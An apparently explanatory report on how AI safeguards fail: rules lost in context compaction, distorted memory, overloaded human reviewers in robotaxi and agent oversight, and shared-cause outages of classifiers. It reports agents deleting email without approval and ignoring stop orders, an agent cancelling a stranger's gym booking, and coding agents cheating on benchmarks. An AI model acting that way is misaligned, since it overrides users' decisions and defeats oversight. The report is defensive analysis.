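Yue attributes the failure to compaction, which is plausible because the workflow had been reliable until an inbox was big enough to need it. But Yue had also been removing "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files and, Windows Central reports, wasn't sure of having found them all. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why three new orders to stop had no effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop". None of Yue's messages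 was just that word, so they may all have gone to the model as ordinary text.

The lost instruction probably still existed on Yue's computer while the agent was deleting email. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk, and compaction changes only what the model receives next. By default, OpenClaw doesn't notify the user when compaction happens.

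### How often rules survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. Once a session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them.

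The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among the 75 that had lost it, so the overall rate breaks down as:

share of sessions with deletions = 0.75 × (28/75) + 0.25 × (2/25) = 0.30

The exposure *u* was therefore 0.75, far above the 0.001 in the earlier classifier example. The agent deleted email in 37% of the exposed sessions and in 8% of the others.

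Wang and colleagues then continued from the same summaries but restated the instruction, which cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13, the agent broke the rule despite having it in context. One explanation is that the summaries had changed the task as well as dropping the rule. Wang and colleagues reproduce one session in which the summary describes the job as deleting promotional and spam email, although Yue's counterpart had asked only for suggestions.

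In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks that each ended with a request the rules forbade, such as emailing a contract outside the company. With the rule in context, no model broke it. After compaction, which summarizes the context, they broke it in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when the rule was never stated, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, which made the problem worse. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit on the summary's length fell from 300 words to 15.

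Compaction mostly increased violations of a company's own rules. For five of these, including a spending limit and a ban on emails in other languages, violations rose by about 50 percentage points. For four rules against the kinds of things models are trained to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, they rose by about 6 points. The company's own rules were more vulnerable because they were only in the context, while compaction can't remove trained refusal. Chen also found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek's model.

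More capable models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and explicitly told them to preserve constraints when summarising. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth lacked 1.93. About 36% of the rules therefore survived ten compactions, whereas only about 3% would have survived if every summary had dropped remaining rules at the same rate as the first. Differences between models probably account for much of the gap, since summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average and those by Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. The agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

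Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions lost 6% of instructions about what to build but 37% of instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can work out what it's building from the files on disk, but an instruction like "leave the billing code alone" may exist only in the conversation. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. Wang and colleagues ran wider tests in which only 17% survived on average, but they mostly used smaller models and placed a single instruction at the start of a very long history.

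A rule can also lose its effect while it's still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models without compaction, some with descriptions of 20 extra tools added to the conversation. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, it always included a required incident number, so a monitor that checked only for the number would have found nothing wrong. Google's Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. All the rules concerned formatting, and nobody has yet shown that a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

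### Lost context and wrong context

Context is *lost* when text the model needs is missing, and *wrong* when the text is present but false, out of date or distorted. A model that has lost a rule falls back on its training, which still prevents some harm. Wrong context can be worse than lost context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of agents whose memory systems only ever add entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, these agents did worse than agents with no memory.

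The same paper describes a distortion called *authority collapse*, in which a memory system rewrites its notes and keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, a note that a colleague suggested a payment might become a note that the payment should go out. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

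Wrong context is also harder to detect, because a program can easily check whether a document is present but not whether it answers the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and included some questions the collection couldn't answer. Google's Gemini declined only 4 of 3,000 questions. It gave 70 wrong answers to questions that the documents did answer, and all 70 came with retrieved text attached.

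### Air France 447

In a parallel case from aviation, a working aircraft lost a protection because the data it relied on became faulty. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its findings in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Investigators concluded that ice crystals probably blocked Air France Flight 447's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the measured speeds then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to "alternate law". In normal law, their usual mode, the computers stop a pilot from pulling the nose so high that the wings lose lift, or stall. Alternate law removes that protection. The copilot at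 the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude. The false readings lasted about a minute at most, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*.

The aircraft's stall protection depended on reliable airspeed data, just as the safety of Yue's agent depended on one sentence in its context. After losing these, the aircraft could still fly and the agent could still delete email. In both cases, the conditions that removed the protection also made it more necessary. The ice left two unprepared pilots flying by hand, and compaction happened in the large inbox that Yue cared about rather than the test inbox.

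The two cases differ in whether the loss was detected. The flight computers had several probes to compare, so they could recognise that the data was wrong, stop using it, and change to a mode that engineers had designed for this situation. Eleven seconds after the trouble began, a copilot said that they had lost the speeds. Yue's agent had a single copy of the rule in its context and no signal that it was gone. The aircraft still crashed despite the detection, and the investigators list the pilots' control inputs among the causes, so a warning helps only if whoever receives it can do the job without the protection.

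### Keeping the rule in force

The most reliable remedy is to enforce the rule in code outside the prompt. If Yue had given the agent permission to read the inbox but not to change it, compaction couldn't have removed that limit. The restriction has to cover every way of taking the action. Yue's agent used terminal commands, so it could have bypassed a confirmation box attached to one delete button. Code also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. Lu and Bengio describe an OpenClaw agent that moved its Australian user up a gym waitlist by cancelling a stranger's place, because the booking system didn't check who was allowed to cancel it. It is easy to program a spending limit or a list of permitted email addresses, but hard to program a rule such as "don't send anything that would embarrass the client".

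Rules that need judgement have to stay in the context, and the best remedy is to re-insert them after every compaction. Chen stored each rule separately and added it back word for word, using about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out rules as users typed them. It captured over 90% of them, and compliance in a two-choice test rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Some products already do part of this. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code reloads its system prompt, the project's instruction file and saved memory after compaction, while a summary replaces the conversation. Users can therefore avoid relying on the summary to preserve a rule by putting it in the instruction file instead of the chat.

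Re-insertion has limits. Somebody has to recognise that an instruction is a rule, and remove it when the user withdraws it so that it doesn't become wrong context. The 13 sessions with deletions after a restated instruction suggest that re-insertion also can't correct a false summary.

Shortening the context can remove safety constraints even when nothing is rewritten. Chen found that deleting the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of trials, compared with 26% for summaries, while a method that always kept the first message led to none. These results don't quite fit with *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which suggests that constraints are lost through rewriting rather than shortening. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results and leaves a placeholder to show the model that something was removed. Clearing tool results is safer mainly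 because it leaves the user's instructions alone.

The remaining option is to fail closed, refusing to act when required context is absent. Before an agent deletes anything, a program could check that the approval rule is still in the prompt, and stop the agent if it isn't. A drug assistant could answer "not checked" when its search finds no record, which would have prevented the 21 false assurances. But most safe drug pairs have no record of a danger either, so the assistant would give the same answer for them unless its database also listed pairs that someone had examined and found safe. Checking that context is present also wouldn't detect wrong context, though dates on the records would help catch some outdated ones. And someone has to decide beforehand what context each action requires, which is feasible for a drug lookup but much harder for an agent that can do almost anything its user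 can.

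## When many systems need human help at once

A system that stops and requests human help when it is uncertain works well only if somebody is free to answer. Self-driving taxis rely on such help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), every operator employs remote workers who advise a car when it can't proceed or is uncertain how to. The workers generally send guidance or an approval, while the car's software controls the steering and braking.

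A *capacity failure* happens when oversight is running but requests arrive faster than it can answer them. A check on whether the service is up finds no fault, because the staff are at their desks and the software works. But an answer that comes ten minutes late doesn't help a car waiting at a junction.

On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble at different times for unrelated reasons, so a company can staff for the average number of requests. A disaster gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, and it can also weaken their connection to the people who help them. A blackout leads to more requests because it turns off traffic signals, and it slows the responses by cutting power to mobile phone masts.

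### How fast a queue grows

Suppose 50 staff take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they clear 100 a minute. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual company.) If 90 requests arrive each minute, the staff keep up. If 150 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a minute:

backlog = (arrival rate − answer rate) × time = (150 − 100) × 20 = 1,000 requests after 20 minutes

wait for a new request = backlog ÷ answer rate = 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 minutes

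The delay continues after its cause has ended, as it does after a classifier outage. If requests then fall to 80 a minute, the staff need another 50 minutes to clear the backlog.

A poor connection makes these delays much worse. Suppose it stretches each exchange from 30 seconds to 45, which cuts the answer rate to about 67 a minute. The staff can still keep up with 60 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog after 20 minutes is about 1,667 requests, and a new request waits 25 minutes instead of 10.

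The formula is most accurate early on. A car waiting for an answer usually sends no further requests, so the number of waiting cars can't exceed the fleet size. But stopped cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It gave the figure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service (Waymo, 2026).

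Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for their reply. According to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

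For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble, though at about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

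The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car couldn't proceed without outside help. One car could account for several stops, though the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car.

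Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a disabled Waymo, and a fire unit that found another blocking its route to a burning building. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo at the substation, but they arrived there at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't have caused that problem.

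People trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. The city was handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. A passenger in a stationary car gave up on customer support after about three minutes because other passengers' calls had overwhelmed it, Transport Topics (2025) reports. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo the location of a car in front of a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

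SFMTA concedes that it is difficult to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. But it identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension prevented new trips but didn't immediately clear the cars already in the street.

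### Backlog or lost signal

Waymo's blog post and filing both attribute the delays to the number of requests, and neither mentions mobile coverage. But two days after the blackout, a company spokesperson said that the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out mobile networks, and that outside experts suspected this had cut the cars off from remote staff.

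The evidence fits patchy coverage but not a complete loss, because disconnected cars couldn't have sent the surge of requests that the staff fell behind on. Patchy coverage would have made the backlog worse by lengthening each exchange. Nobody outside Waymo can use the queue formula to estimate how much worse, because at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

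In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offers two other explanations, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly. The order of answers matters when robotaxis are blocking one another, because staff may have to free the car in front before the one behind it can act on its answer.

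### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, a Waymo director said that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

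The robotaxi safety expert Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophes. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

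Backup staff would help, but a company would need many of them. In the illustrative queue, if 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits 10 minutes. Cutting that to two minutes would take 250 staff instead of 50, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Marking a blackout region takes less work because one decision replaces hundreds of requests. It also keeps working if the connection fails later, as long as the cars have already received the message.

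The drawback is that it removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the staff's answers changed what a car did, and Waymo's filing gives no figure for that. The human check can also fail. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

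Regulators have been slow to address the problem. At a conference in January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the count of stops three weeks later. San Francisco then asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed decision in the same proceeding, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), issued that September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle types, but has no section on the blackout.

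Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it. The office also found no federal standards for the work. Its report focuses more on signal delay, which for Waymo averages 150 milliseconds to staff in the US and 250 milliseconds to staff overseas. That delay could matter when a car needs advice quickly, but it is negligible compared with several minutes in a queue.

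### Cruise and Apollo Go

Two other stoppages look more like failures of the link itself, which more staff wouldn't have fixed. On 18 May 2022 Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, lost contact with its entire San Francisco fleet for 20 minutes. According to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the passengers or use the system for steering stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise maintained that the cars had been able to move over. On 28 June nearly 60 cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a server.

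The second company is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology firm Baidu. On 31 March 2026 its cars stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Police recorded no injuries and blamed a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause.

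Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents this explanation as fact but gives no source. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still hadn't disclosed it in September, after service had resumed in parts of the city, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

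If Zhu is right, the stoppage began with a lost link, and the unanswered calls suggest a capacity failure followed. China responded more forcefully than California. It stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed only after an industry-wide safety review. A mandatory national standard, awaiting approval in the summer, would require cars to manage on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that met the standard would therefore cope with both a lost link and an overloaded help desk.

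### When stopping is no longer safe

A robotaxi that stops until a person responds is failing closed, which is usually sensible for a single car. A former Waymo product manager told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that it would be worse for the cars to keep driving aimlessly and cause damage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told them that drivers go around one stalled Waymo, but that several stacked together look dangerous.

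Suppose an ambulance has to pass through 10 of a city's 1,000 junctions. If one stopped car blocks a random junction, the ambulance has a 1% chance of meeting it, and can probably take another street. If stopped cars block 200 junctions, the chance of meeting at least one rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and many of the other streets are blocked too. These numbers are also invented, and a stopped car often leaves room to pass. But the example shows how a company could test one car's stopping behaviour, correctly find it safe, and still have an unsafe fleet.

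The earlier rule favours failing closed when *H* > *V*/*q*, where *V* is the loss from blocking an ordinary request and *q* is the chance that stopping prevents harm. The rule treats *V* as fixed, but on a road *V* rises with the number of cars that have already stopped, and it rises further when ambulances are busy. If *V* is ten times as high in a blackout, the harm needed to justify stopping is ten times as great, unless *q* has also risen. It may well have, since a dark junction full of impatient drivers is more dangerous than a normal one.

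A car that pulls over before waiting for help avoids much of this dilemma, but whether it can always reach a safe state on its own depends on its design. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a stranded car should reach. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. By his reasoning, if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably isn't fully self-driving, because it still needs somebody to rescue it.

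### Agents waiting for approval

AI agents that need permission to act can produce the same surge. If several thousand agents at one company lost access to a shared database, each might propose a workaround and ask a person to approve it, with the requests arriving within seconds of one another. A company can also start another thousand agents in minutes, long before it could hire anyone to supervise them, whereas putting another thousand cars on the road takes months.

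Failing closed usually does less harm with an agent than with a car, because a waiting agent doesn't block an ambulance. The danger is that human oversight weakens without any visible stoppage. If 150 requests arrive each minute, the 50 staff in the queue example can keep the backlog at zero by spending 20 seconds on each request instead of 30. A dashboard that tracks waiting times would then show no problem. Users of coding agents already approve nearly every prompt they see, so their scrutiny has little room to fall further.

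An agent may also carry on without waiting for review. Some monitors review an agent's work only after it has finished, so a backlog means more unreviewed work is already in use. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to a generic AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. They point out that a monitor's risk score may arrive after the code has entered the codebase. They also list reasons a shutdown command might come too late, such as a slow decision procedure or a warning stuck in a queue.

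Carlucci and colleagues require the system to detect when an AI's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards and oversight were built for, and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the AI to what they can cover. They also warn that a growing volume of code competes for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention, so the requirement extends naturally to workload. When the reviewers fall behind, the company has to add capacity or slow the agents down.

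A simple way to do this is to limit the number of requests awaiting review. If the staff clear 100 a minute and the company wants every answer within two minutes, the limit is 200. At 150 requests a minute, the queue reaches that limit after four minutes, and the system then holds back new work until the queue shrinks. If a monitor reviews work afterwards, the company can instead pause an agent when its oldest unreviewed action is more than two minutes old. Neither limit detects reviewers who are rushing, so the company would also have to track how long they spend on each decision, or add test requests that they should reject.

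The limit has to take effect early. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. In the illustrative queue, that delay would leave a backlog of 2,750 and a wait of more than 27 minutes. Holding back new tasks also doesn't help agents already halfway through a job, just as cancelling new rides didn't clear the junctions.

Someone also needs the authority to slow agents down. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published rules name who can expand an AI's deployment but not who can cut it back. Their study used only public documents, so companies may have such a person without saying so. The researchers also haven't tested whether slowing agents works in practice. With an automatic limit, nobody would have to make an unpopular decision during an emergency, but people would still have to resist raising the limit whenever work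 piled up.

If a thousand agents are stuck on the same question, the reviewers can also answer it once and apply the answer to all of them, much as Waymo now does with blackout regions. One person can then spend 10 minutes on a decision that would otherwise get 20 seconds. But if that person is wrong, all thousand agents make the same mistake.

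## Common-cause failure: one fault behind several safeguards

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. A second safeguard is usually there to keep working when the main one fails, but a shared cause can disable both.

Suppose a company screens prompts with a classifier, keeps a backup classifier ready, and finds both down at once. If both went down because the data centre they shared lost power, this is a common-cause failure. If the main classifier ran out of memory in the same hour that the backup's security certificate expired, it is a coincidence. If the main classifier crashed and its traffic then overloaded the backup, it is a *cascade*, in which one component's failure causes others to fail. Users can't tell these apart, but the remedies differ. Moving the backup to another building would have helped with the power cut but not with the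 overload, which a backup with more capacity could have handled.

The line between a common cause and a cascade depends on what counts as a component. If the data centre counts as one, its failure caused the classifiers to fail, which looks like a cascade. Nuclear engineers model known shared equipment, such as a power supply, as a separate component, and keep the term "common-cause failure" for the remaining shared causes. For example, Air France 447 carried three airspeed probes in case one failed, but the same ice probably blocked more than one of them at once.

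### What AI components have in common

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1998 guidance on common-cause failure separates the root cause of a failure from the *coupling factor*, the thing the components share that exposes them all to it. A power cut is a root cause, and being in the same building is a coupling factor. Nobody can foresee every root cause, but an operator can list the coupling factors in advance. AI systems have at least six:

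| Coupling factor | How one fault reaches several components |
|---|---|
| Cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) | A power, cooling or network fault stops the model, its classifier and the document search together |
| Content-delivery network (servers that relay traffic between users and websites) | Requests to several AI providers fail before reaching any of them |
| Login service | The application, its safeguards and the staff who supervise it all lose access |
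| Configuration push | One bad settings file reaches every copy, in every region, within minutes |
| Shared model | The input check and the output check call the same classifier, so both stop when it does |
| Software update | Every copy receives the same bug |

Running copies of a safeguard in several regions protects against a local power cut, but not against a faulty configuration change sent to every region. In Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, a database copied one faulty policy change around the world within seconds. Two checks that share a model can also get the same request wrong even when both are running. That is a separate problem and has different remedies.

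The login service is easy to overlook as part of a safeguard. On 29 September 2026 many Claude users couldn't sign in, start new chats or coding sessions, make purchases or upload files, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). The company asked people who were still signed in not to sign out, and existing conversations mostly worked by then. It didn't identify the faulty part, but a shared account service would explain why such different features failed together. If a company's human reviewers and its agents relied on one login service, a similar fault could lock out a reviewer starting a shift while agents with open sessions kept running.

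### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to quantify failures from shared causes is the *beta-factor model*, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. Let *Q* be the probability that a given copy of a component is down at a random moment, and let β be the share of its failures that disable all copies at once. Then a copy is down from a shared cause with probability β*Q*, and from a fault of its own with probability (1 − β)*Q*.

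Two copies are both down if a shared cause has struck, or if each happens to have a fault of its own at the same moment. The separate faults are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

probability that both are down ≈ [(1 − β)*Q*]² + β*Q*

(The result is approximate because it counts twice the very rare moments when both of these things are true.)

If two copies of a classifier are each down 0.1% of the time (*Q* = 0.001) and one failure in ten is shared (β = 0.1), the formula gives a probability of 0.0009² + 0.0001, or about 0.0001, that both are down at once. If the copies failed independently, the probability would be 0.001², or 0.000001, which is a hundred times smaller. Over a year, shared failures increase the time without a working classifier from about half a minute to about 53 minutes.

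Adding a third copy would cut the time without a classifier by only about 26 seconds a year. It turns the square into a cube, which makes the chance of coincidental failure negligible, but it leaves the β*Q* term unchanged. Keeping two copies and halving β to 0.05 would cut the time by about 26 *minutes* a year.

Shared causes produce more simultaneous failures than coincidence does once β exceeds about *Q*. For a component that is down 0.1% of the time, that threshold is one shared failure in a thousand. So as the individual copies become more reliable, shared causes account for a larger proportion of simultaneous failures.

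### What the alpha-factor model adds

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause hits every copy. This is always true with two copies, but with three or more, some shared faults hit only two. Nuclear analysts developed the *alpha-factor model* in the 1980s to account for these partial failures. In this model, α₁ is the share of failure events that hit one copy, α₂ is the share that hit exactly two, and so on.

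Suppose an operator runs three copies, each down 0.1% of the time (526 minutes a year), and has a log of 100 failures of about equal length. Of these, 95 hit one copy, 4 hit two and 1 hit all three, so α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.04 and α₃ = 0.01. Counting each copy separately gives 95 + 8 + 3 = 106 breakdowns, an average of 35.3 per copy.

- **All three down:** this happened once for every 35.3 breakdowns of a given copy, or 2.8% of its downtime, which is about 15 minutes a year.
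- **A given pair down:** this happened in the one failure that hit everything and in a third of the four that hit two copies, so 2.33 times. That is 6.6% of a copy's downtime, or about 35 minutes a year.

In this example, the third copy cuts the time without a classifier from 35 minutes to 15. A beta-factor model fitted to the same log has β = 11/106, or about 0.1, and predicts about 55 minutes with all three down. The finding that a third copy barely helps therefore comes partly from the model's assumption. That assumption is most accurate when the copies are identical and receive the same software and settings, because they then share any bugs.

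### Where the numbers come from

With two copies, an engineer can estimate β from a log of failures. If *n*₁ events hit one copy and *n*₂ hit both, then

β = 2*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)

With 18 single failures and one double failure, β is 2/20, or 0.1. Without the double failure, the estimate would be zero, and with a second one it would be 0.18. A single plant has too few shared failures for a stable estimate, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pools reports from plants across the United States. Under its guidance, analysts then judge, event by event, whether the same thing could have happened at the plant they are studying.

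IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the controllers that shut down a chemical plant, offers another way to estimate β for operators without much data. Engineers score their design on a checklist that includes physical separation, diversity and staff training, and the score determines β, which is between 0.5% and 10% for a basic pair. The checklist is for hardware faults, but a database change and a settings file caused the worst cloud outages described here. An AI company that used the checklist could therefore get a reassuringly low β that left out its main source of shared failures.

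AI companies publish nothing comparable to the nuclear data. OpenAI's status page lists uptime separately for 14 parts of its developer service. In early September 2026 it gave 99.995% for Chat Completions, through which developers send requests to a model, and 100% for Moderations, a classifier they can use to screen text. Those figures give *Q* for each part but don't show how often the parts fail together. If two parts are each down 0.1% of the time, their outages could overlap completely or never. OpenAI also averages the figures across customers and models, which can hide a fault that affected only some of them.

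Incident records are more detailed, but they usually leave out the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) covers an outage from 00:50 to 02:10 UTC on 22 September. It lists five affected models and four products, and Anthropic reports that it found the cause but doesn't describe it. Anyone estimating β would need to know the cause, because the errors count as a shared failure only if they came from one fault rather than five separate ones.

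Without data, an operator can at least write down the assumption of independence and challenge it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, in which engineers look for *defeaters* (reasons a claim might not hold) and address them. For example, "Both classifiers run in the same cloud region" is a defeater for the claim that they fail independently. Finding a defeater doesn't give a value for β, but 0.1 is a much better guess than zero, the value implied by multiplying the two failure rates.

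### When it helps for components to fail together

Overlapping failures are bad when one safeguard is the backup for another. Overlap between a safeguard and the model it guards can be good, because a model that is down can't produce anything harmful. For a product that fails open, exposure is the time when the safeguard is down and the model isn't:

exposure = P(safeguard down) − P(safeguard and model both down)

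Suppose a chatbot and its guardrail are each down 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, they are almost never down together, so the chatbot runs without its guardrail about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If 80% of the guardrail's downtime overlaps with the chatbot's, that exposure falls to 0.1% − 0.08% = 0.02%, or less than two hours a year. Ideally, a guardrail would go down only when the model does. Claude Fable's activation probe is close to this ideal because it runs on the model's own servers. A guardrail on another company's servers is further from it, however reliable those servers are.

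This is a reason to run a chatbot's guardrail next to its model, but it applies only if a stopped model is harmless, which isn't true in a moving car. If the driving software fails, something else has to stop the car, and if the same fault takes down the link to remote staff, they can't help. Correlation makes this dangerous combination more common. With the same figures, the driving software and the remote link would both be down for about seven hours a year instead of half a minute.

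An agent in the middle of a task falls somewhere between the two. It may have copied half a database, or opened a server to the internet for a short test and not yet closed it. A command it has already started can keep running after the model stops. If the monitoring has gone down too, nobody sees any of this. The parts also come back at different times after a shared fault. If an agent restarts ten minutes before its classifier, it runs without that safeguard for ten minutes. It may also restart without all of its context. During the login trouble on 29 September, Anthropic warned that some messages sent in the preceding hour might not have been saved.

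That reassurance also no longer holds if the operator sends traffic elsewhere when the model is down. Many companies use *failover*, an automatic switch to a backup, which may be another provider's model. If the guardrail is part of the main provider's product, the backup runs without it. For example, a company that buys Claude Fable and keeps a downloaded model in reserve would switch from a model with classifiers to one with only its trained refusals, unless the company had added its own guardrails.

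The product is then exposed in two situations, when the guardrail is down and the main model is up, and whenever the main model is down:

| What happens when the main model is down | Exposure if outages are independent | Exposure if 80% of downtime is shared |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot stops | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Traffic goes to an unguarded backup model | 0.20% | 0.12% |

When outages are shared, failover makes the exposure six times as large. The backup may also refuse fewer harmful requests than the main model, which would increase the harm from each hour of exposure. None of this shows up as downtime, since users get answers throughout.

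A workaround can also outlast the outage that prompted it. After Cloudflare's failure in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected firms, including what emergency changes they had made to their traffic routing, who had approved those changes, and whether there was a plan to undo them. A website that routes traffic around Cloudflare comes back online without Cloudflare's filters against bots and attacks. If nobody reverses the change for a week, a three-hour outage leaves the site without those filters for that whole week. The same could happen to a company that switches its assistant to an unguarded model as a temporary fix.

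### The outages of 3 September 2026

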